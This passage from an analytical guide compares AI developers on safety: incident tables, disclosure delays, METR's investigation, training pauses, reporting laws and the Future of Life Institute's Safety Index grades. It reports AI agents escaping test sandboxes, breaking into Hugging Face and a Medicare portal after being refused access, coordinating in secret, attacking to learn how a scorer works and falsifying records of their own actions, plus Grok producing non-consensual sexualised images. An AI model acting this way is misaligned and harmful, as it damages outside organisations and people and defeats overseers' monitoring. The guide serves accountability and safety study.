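| Severity | Control of some servers; stolen credentials and limited private data | Aggregate statistics and internal file names; no sign of access to patient records | One production database entered; harmful software on 15 systems; about 9,000 targets scanned | Sexualised images of women and children without their consent |
| Preventable? | Yes. OpenAI missed warnings from late May and did not run its usual monitors | Probably. The agent had internet access but not the usual safeguards | Yes. A test environment was wrongly connected to the internet | Yes. The requests were foreseeable |
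| Who discovered it? | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look | Users and journalists |
| Time to disclosure | 1 day after OpenAI made the connection | At least 29 days to tell the agency, and 43 until the public knew | 7 days from the start of the review | The images were already public |
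| What changed? | Training pause, stricter isolation, wider monitoring, new rules for escalation | Apology, a wider search, a promise to notify sooner | Halt to cyber evaluations, then automatic blocking and wider monitoring | Limits on who could make images, then a block on such edits |

xAI's Grok caused the clearest harm to people. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or nearly so, and it often did. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A fair comparison should include this harm even though it wasn't catastrophic as safety frameworks use the term,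 because a company that doesn't stop a foreseeable and visible misuse gives outsiders little reason to trust it to stop subtler ones.

The Medicare case shows why severity needs two judgements, one of the harm done and one of the harm the same behaviour could do elsewhere. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal held statistics for researchers, not personal records. But the agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke in after being refused access. The same behaviour at a more sensitive site could have done far more damage.

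### Why OpenAI and Anthropic didn't stop the incidents earlier

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face attack. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand the significance of that activity. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Within days agents had found another way out, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. The leaders had fixed the immediate problem without establishing why it happened, which is a common reason organisations fail to learn from small failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the same missed signs.

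OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on these tests. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the July versions may not have done as well. OpenAI also found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when given the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT users get.

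The tests created some of the pressure. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to say that a task is broken or to stop, which addresses a cause of the attack that stronger security would not remove.

Anthropic's failure was more basic. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to a passage from Anthropic's report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. We can therefore learn less about the models' willingness to break rules from these incidents than from the Hugging Face case, where some agents recognised that the attack was outside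 their task and continued anyway. We can still learn at least as much about the company, since somebody could have checked the connection before the tests began.

Anthropic's detection was also poor at first. Its earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) described OpenAI's disclosure as what prompted the review. So Anthropic's record looked clean for about three months because the company had not searched for incidents. The wider scan later found a fourth case.

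All four cases happened in tests built by one partner, the security company Irregular. Meta and Google have also had cases in Irregular's tests, but the table has no columns for them because noting only that the cases happened would not help answer any of the five questions. A shared supplier makes incident counts harder to compare, because one mistake by the supplier can raise the totals of several developers. A fair comparison would hold each developer responsible for how well it checked its supplier's work and how it responded, but would not treat the incidents as independent evidence that all of the developers were careless.

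### How quickly they told the people affected

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified the agent as its own on 21 July, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disclosed this quickly, a day after making the connection, but it took longer to detect the attack, which began on 11 July and did not set off OpenAI's own alarm until 19 July.

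OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. It sent the message to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September and the public on 24 September.

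Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He called its response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

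Kwon's explanation is plausible for a delay of a few days but weaker for four weeks. OpenAI could have told the agency what it knew while continuing to investigate, and the agency needed to fix the weakness. OpenAI acted within a day in the Hugging Face case, where the victim already knew about the attack, but took a month in the Medicare case, where the victim did not. There may be an innocent reason, since the Medicare case was one of many found in an enormous search. But a reader should give more weight to how a company behaves when nobody else is likely to find out.

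The affected organisation can also cause some of the delay in telling the public. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity told a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. It is therefore fairer to measure how long the developer took to notify the victim, and to judge separately who was responsible for any public silence after that. By this standard, the 29 days before the email count against OpenAI, but the 14 days after it mostly don't.

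Anthropic published within a week of starting its review and said that it had notified everyone affected. In October it disclosed more cases, which it considered less serious. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, one Claude model had sent police a false tip about a murder, and agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Because of these disclosures, Anthropic's list of incidents would be longer than that of a rival that had never checked its records for stray web forms.

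### What METR could and could not verify

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the two organizations published their findings on the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research produced METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, as usual, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

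The team had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. From these it established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, because they believed the scorer would reject the answers they had already obtained by cheating. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records.

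METR could also estimate how complete its evidence was. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and judged that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves some of the credit for this. The first batch contained only about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, but OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set.

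METR's analysis left some important matters uncertain. METR had so much data that it had to rely on AI agents for much of the work, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lying but said it might have missed some. It couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message archive, but couldn't rule it out because OpenAI copied the archive after the agents had gained control of the system that held it.

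The scope of the inquiry matters more for judging OpenAI. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave that shorter period for the whole inquiry. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

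METR's findings therefore help readers judge severity, but hardly help at all in judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack, who noticed what, or whether the remedies work. For those questions, readers have only OpenAI's account, which is more credible because it is detailed and unflattering in places. But METR did not confirm that account, so it is a mistake to cite "an independent investigation" in support of OpenAI's reforms.

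OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text, though METR could disclose the scope and terms of its work. METR said that, apart from redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted it required by law if companies would not agree to it.

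The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address those causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries can provide basic facts sooner.

### Whether a pause counts for or against a developer

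After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued. In September it paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start around 20 September, about five days before OpenAI announced the pause.

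Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began, when it found the first suspicious records. This removed the danger to outsiders. But unlike a halt to training, a halt to testing means the developer learns less about what its models can do. If it kept training or releasing models during a long halt, it could end up knowing less about more capable systems.

Critics can argue that a pause is an admission that the company ran a risk it couldn't control and stopped only after somebody else's systems had been harmed. OpenAI's second pause strengthens this argument, because a model escaped even after the company had spent part of the summer tightening its defences. Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the improved environment, and they found further ways to escape and reach the internet.

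OpenAI's defenders can reply that every developer working with such models will have failures, and that the difference between developers is whether they stop. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and it contained the September escape itself, whereas in July the victim noticed first. OpenAI also says its testing found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The company has said it expects to pause again, which is more realistic than promising that nothing else will go wrong.

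An incident is evidence about a company's safeguards before it happened, while a pause in response is evidence about the company's priorities afterwards. Pausing should never make a developer look worse than carrying on after the same incident would have. Otherwise companies would have a reason not to pause, or to pause secretly. But a pause shouldn't cancel out the incident. A developer that avoided the breach, and so had no reason to pause, deserves a better rating than one that recovered well.

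How much credit a company deserves for a pause depends on what it did with the pause. OpenAI made several changes after July. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should stop the activity that triggered it. Anthropic introduced a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own test software, though it found configuration errors that models had used without compromising anything outside.

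OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it set that standard itself and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new defences publicly on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not comment on them before the decision. A pause would be stronger evidence if the company began by publishing the conditions for ending it and let an outside evaluator confirm that it had met them. Stopping before any harm occurs is even better evidence, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

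### What databases and reporting laws add

Incident databases help people find cases they might have missed, but they can't supply the detection rates and measures of use that a fair comparison needs. Their totals also depend on what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's automated monitor. An AI system wrote its summary from press coverage, and it carries a warning that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry covers breaches of three organisations by three models. Somebody else could reasonably count three incidents, and a third person might count every run in which a model attacked a real target. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could likewise be one entry or a hundred. Anyone who compares totals should check that each developer's cases were divided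 in the same way.

Databases that draw on the press also contain only what somebody has made public. Reporting laws could fill that gap, but they define incidents narrowly. SB 53's deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, applies only to a "critical safety incident". The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

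The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A regulator could argue that it met the last part of the definition, because agents tried to fool the scorer and falsify their records in a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was experimental and did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would be even harder to fit under the definition. So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report a break-in at a foreign government's website, in which case the 29 days it took to do so would not have broken the 15-day limit.

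New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours starting in January 2027. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome this. That month, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by their models' unauthorised activity and to fix the problems. That demand may help those affected more than California's law does, because a developer can notify the state without telling a hospital or school that an agent has been inside its systems.

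A duty to report also doesn't reveal incidents that a developer never finds. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records as far back as November 2025. A developer that kept fewer records, or didn't search them, would have less to report and could still comply with the law. Regulators could fix this by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, search those records to a common standard, and publish how much they searched alongside what they found.

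## Combining the evidence into a comparison of developers

How developers rank depends on whether they are compared on frameworks, outside tests, staffing or incidents. OpenAI scored almost level with Anthropic on its written framework, and FAR.AI could not reliably defeat the safeguards of either company's model. But OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence and what to do where it is missing. The Future of Life Institute makes both decisions in its AI Safety Index, the broadest current comparison.

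### How reviewers' opinions become grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and who else tests it.
- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, incidents and military use.
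- Safety frameworks (4) follows the four dimensions of SaferAI's 65-criteria assessment.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans, monitoring and research for keeping future systems under control.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary codes and lobbying on AI laws.

The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and from a survey of 35 questions, which five companies answered. It gave this evidence to seven outside reviewers, all volunteers and mostly professors of computer science or AI governance. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. The Institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer of governance could give most weight to legal structure and another to whistleblowing. It averaged the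 reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores equally. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus moves a grade by about a third of a point.

Each domain counts equally but contains a different number of indicators, so an average indicator in existential safety makes up about 4% of the total, while one in information sharing makes up less than 2%.

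| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
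| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The Institute's prose sometimes differs from its table. The prose gives OpenAI a C+ and says that no company exceeded C- for existential safety, although the best grade was D+. The table is the version to quote, because its overall letter grades fit the published scores. Press reports have added other mistakes. For example, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, swapped the ranks of Z.ai, which was fifth, and DeepSeek, which was eighth.

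The reviewers' comments explain some of the grades. Anthropic did well on information sharing partly because it was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a detailed specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI led narrowly on risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used more varied outside testers. Meta's grade for current harms reflects a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm.

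### How much the decimals mean

Readers can check the scores by converting the letter grades to numbers and averaging them. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the Institute reported 2.66. The same calculation gives a lower score than the Institute reported for all nine companies, with gaps from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai.

The likely reason is that the Institute rounds letters down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it is listed as a C+ in the table. Rounding down loses the most information in an F, which covers every score from zero to just under 0.7. Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba Cloud has two, which helps explain why they swap places in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud leads by 0.68 to 0.57 when the scores are recomputed from the letters, but Z.ai leads by 0.88 to 0.87 in the official scores.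 The official scores are presumably more accurate, since the Institute has the unrounded grades. But they are averages of a few people's opinions, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to show which company is safer.

Letter grades can also exaggerate a change. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C in July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28.

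A developer's score can also stay steady when its practices change a lot. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), then 2.67 and 2.66 in the next two editions. Between the last two, it dropped its pause commitment, and one reviewer thought that doing so had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers liked the detail of the new document, including its definitions, threat modelling and outside reviews. The higher grade may be a reasonable overall judgement, but a reader who considers pause commitments essential couldn't tell from it that Anthropic had dropped one.

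### Giving existential safety half the weight

Someone who worries most about losing control of very capable AI could object that existential safety deserves more than a sixth of the total. If it gets half and the other five domains get a tenth each, the new score is 0.6 times the published overall score plus 0.4 times the existential safety score. The Institute publishes only a letter for each domain, so the result is a range. For example, Anthropic's D+ could be anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7, if the Institute does round down.

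Another objection is that information sharing measures openness rather than safety. The last column of the table below therefore leaves out that domain and weights the other five equally.

| Developer | Published score | Half the weight on existential safety | Without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.12–2.28 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.89–2.05 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.61–1.73 | 1.81–1.87 |
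| Meta | 1.32 | 0.79–1.07 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.39–0.67 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.28–0.56 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.48 | 0.20–0.26 |

If existential safety gets half the weight, the top three stay in the same order whatever the unrounded grades are. Meta almost certainly stays fourth. Below Meta, the ranges overlap so much that most of the order is unknown. xAI could overtake Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral could overtake xAI. The scores fall a lot, and Anthropic drops from a C+ to a C.

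If the information sharing domain is left out, only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is in doubt. It is hard to find a weighting that puts any company other than Anthropic first. If the other five domains are weighted equally, OpenAI could pass Anthropic only if risk assessment counted for more than 57% of the total.

Changing the weights makes so little difference because the companies that do well in one domain mostly do well in the others. Those companies may be more careful, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers let a general impression of a company influence every grade, or if some companies publish more about everything they do. Changing the weights wouldn't reveal an error that affects all six domains.

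### Grading companies on what they disclose

The Institute's reviewers didn't treat missing information consistently. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others were mildly reassured that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

The Institute also counts answering its survey as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, the difference between an F and an A on the survey indicator would change a company's overall score by about 0.07. That is less than most of the gaps in the table, but seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Z.ai may have gained from another indicator too, because its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement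 that it can be done safely. No other company's leaders signed. Signing shows support for a policy, but it doesn't show that a company's own practices are safe.

The survey's indirect effect is probably larger. Sixteen of its questions are about whistleblowing, and reviewers used the answers in grading governance. xAI completed the survey for the December 2025 edition but not for this one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Its grades fell most in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), the two domains where a missing survey lowers grades the most. xAI may have become less safe in those six months, but some of the drop could be due to the missing survey.

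In the Institute's defence, it sent every company the same questions and published the replies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. It is fair to lower a company's grade for refusing to answer reasonable questions about safety, but only once. At present, a company that stays silent can lose marks for not answering and then lose more in other domains because the answers are missing.

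Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because the state already regulates them. For example, binding Chinese rules require security assessments before release, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. The Institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, so that they wouldn't assume a company lacked a safety practice just because it hadn't promised it. The Institute also told them that no binding national rule in China deals with frontier risks, so the law doesn't make up for missing promises about the risks that matter most.

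Mistral told AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify. This is partly right, because one indicator assesses whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once users have the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no response.

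### What the publisher wants

The Future of Life Institute wants binding regulation of AI, so it benefits when its Index shows that voluntary measures have failed. Its summary says the Index should create "reputational pressure" on companies. Tegmark told Krishan that the race between developers can end well only if everyone is subject to binding safety standards. Some reviewers have similar aims. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. On the Institute's page for this edition, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

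This affects the absolute grades more than the ranking. A reviewer who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence will probably give every company a low grade for existential safety, so it would be rash to treat Anthropic's D+ as a neutral measurement. But that reviewer has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI. The exception is the lobbying indicator, on which a company scores higher by supporting the kind of law the Institute wants. That indicator is part of the information sharing domain, and leaving out the whole domain hardly changed the ranking.

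The Institute replies that it only collects the evidence and leaves the scoring to reviewers it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It asks them to grade against absolute standards, publishes the evidence they saw, and admits that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether seven reviewers agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered the average. Suppose four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade from C to F. The domain score would fall by 0.5 and the overall score by 0.08, which is more than the change that lost OpenAI its C+. Confidentiality may help academics be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but the Institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

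### What has happened since 3 June

The Institute says on its website that the Index doesn't cover events after its cut-off date. The Index graded OpenAI on GPT-5.5, Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7 and xAI on Grok 4.1, and all three have since released newer models. The grades also predate the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, the embedded evaluators and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

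The reviewers noticed one of the weaknesses behind the July attack, which came from an internal test. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI still ranked first in risk assessment, the only domain in which it did. Its tests were broad, but they came too late to cover the period in which its agents did the most harm.

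The new evidence could move OpenAI from second place to third. OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.27, or a total of 1.62 points across six domains. If reviewers reacted to the summer's incidents by cutting OpenAI's grade for current harms from C to F, it would lose between 1.3 and 2.3 points. Anthropic also had incidents, but it led OpenAI by 2.28 points, so it would lose first place only if its reassessment were much worse than OpenAI's.

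Newer tests don't clearly favour Google DeepMind, though. Its model did far worse than OpenAI's on FAR.AI's leaderboard and had mixed results in Gray Swan's tracker. iAfrica reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in that tracker for avoiding reward hacking, while xAI's Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes in 50.9% of cases. The Grok result fits xAI's low grade. These tests provide useful updates on how models behave, but they can't replace the Index because they don't cover governance or staffing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the Index doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

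### AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two other comparisons are often cited alongside the Index, but both are older and each measures something narrower.

| | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Safety practices, harms and disclosure | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks | How much companies disclose about their models |
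| Companies | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Who scores | Seven reviewers, by letter grade | One person, in percentages | Academic researchers, on 100 indicators |
| Last updated | July 2026 (evidence to 3 June) | September 2025 | December 2025 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, built AI Lab Watch largely by himself. He listed actions that companies could take to reduce that risk and scored how fully each company had taken them. An archived copy of the site (Stein-Perlman, 2025) shows that the companies' ranking can depend on which actions are scored. Google DeepMind scored highest on planning for dangerous capabilities, with 26% to Anthropic's 14% and OpenAI's 0%. But it scored only 13% on sharing information about risks, behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (32%) and xAI (28%). No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its model weights from the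 most capable attackers, an area that the Future of Life Institute mostly couldn't assess.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it showed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it is now best used as a list of questions and a record of the companies at that time.

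The AI Safety Index isn't independent of AI Lab Watch or SaferAI. For the index, the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in the existential safety domain and SaferAI's evidence in the safety frameworks domain. When these comparisons agree, it may be partly because they share sources.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic of the three on disclosure. It scores companies on 100 indicators, and the researchers made several of them stricter for the latest edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers prepared reports for the six that didn't, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic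 didn't submit a report even though it has the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, which is a good reason not to treat participation in any single survey as a test of openness.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Klyman had taken a job at Google in October 2025, after they had finalised the scores, and a colleague had reviewed his work. The index assessed models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 but left out Z.ai.

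### Making your own comparison

A comparison should start with minimum standards, chosen before you look at the answers, because in an average, a strength in one area can make up for a failure in another. For example, Alibaba Cloud ranks above xAI in the AI Safety Index, largely because it did much better on current harms, even though xAI has published a safety framework and Alibaba Cloud hasn't. If you think no company should build frontier models without a published framework, Alibaba Cloud fails regardless of its benchmark results.

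The table applies three possible standards. It separates "no" from "unknown", which a letter grade can't do.

| Developer | Has published its own safety framework | Has published a whistleblowing policy | A body outside management can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, the board |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | In part | Unknown |
| Meta | Yes | In part | Not under its framework |
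| xAI | Yes | No | Not under its framework |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No | No | Unknown |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the third standard, although it ranks lower overall. Someone who preferred one of the two could easily pick standards that favoured it, which is a good reason to choose the standards before comparing the companies. These standards also assess what companies have written. You could add one for conduct, such as telling the victims of an incident within a week, which OpenAI would have failed in the Medicare case.

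The next step is to score the remaining companies, still counting unknowns separately. Suppose you ask ten equally important questions. Company A meets six standards and fails three, with one unknown. Company B meets four and fails one, with five unknown. A scores higher, 60% to 40%, if you count unknowns as failures, but B scores higher, 80% to 67%, if you ignore them. Neither result is reliable, because each depends on a guess about what B hasn't revealed.

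Giving a range is more honest, from the score if the developer fails every unknown standard to the score if it meets them all. A gets 60–70% and B gets 40–90%, so you can't yet say which is better. Whether or not A meets its one unknown standard, B will be ahead if it meets at least four of its five unknowns and behind if it meets one or none.

A comparison should also record why each answer is unknown. Nobody may have asked the question, or the company may have refused to answer it, perhaps for a good reason such as keeping thieves from learning how it protects its weights. A refusal without a good reason justifies leaning towards the lower end of the range. If nobody has asked, that justifies only asking. The width of the range shows how much of a company's low score comes from known failures. Without detection rates, the comparison should list a company's incident rate as unknown.

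The next step is to try several sets of weights, including one that somebody who disagrees with you would choose, and to report only the differences that appear under all of them. With the AI Safety Index, you could say that the top three companies score well above the other six, but not that Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud.

The last step is to date the comparison and record what would change it. Anthropic's place could change if a compliance review found that staff hadn't followed the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind partly because it has searched more widely for incidents, so there would be a strong reason to reverse their order if Google DeepMind searched its records as widely and found little. If xAI's undisclosed practices are good, it could improve the lower end of its range just by answering the next survey.

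## Deciding whether a particular job does more harm than good

Someone who ranks one developer clearly above the others still has to consider the particular job before deciding whether to work there. Among people who worry about AI risk, some would refuse any job at any frontier developer, some choose by company, some choose by role, and some think working inside one can be the best way to reduce the risk. Nearly everyone who argues publicly about this has a stake in the answer.

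### Four positions and the people who hold them

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether to work at a frontier developer, he always says no. In a June 2025 post, he argued that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on course to make it safe. He makes no exception for safety jobs, because he thinks most safety work there either improves the product or gives the companies an excuse to continue. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps developers control their models, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Rogero also doubts that employees could raise the alarm at the decisive moment, because junior staff won't see the most sensitive information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single event that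 outsiders would accept as proof.

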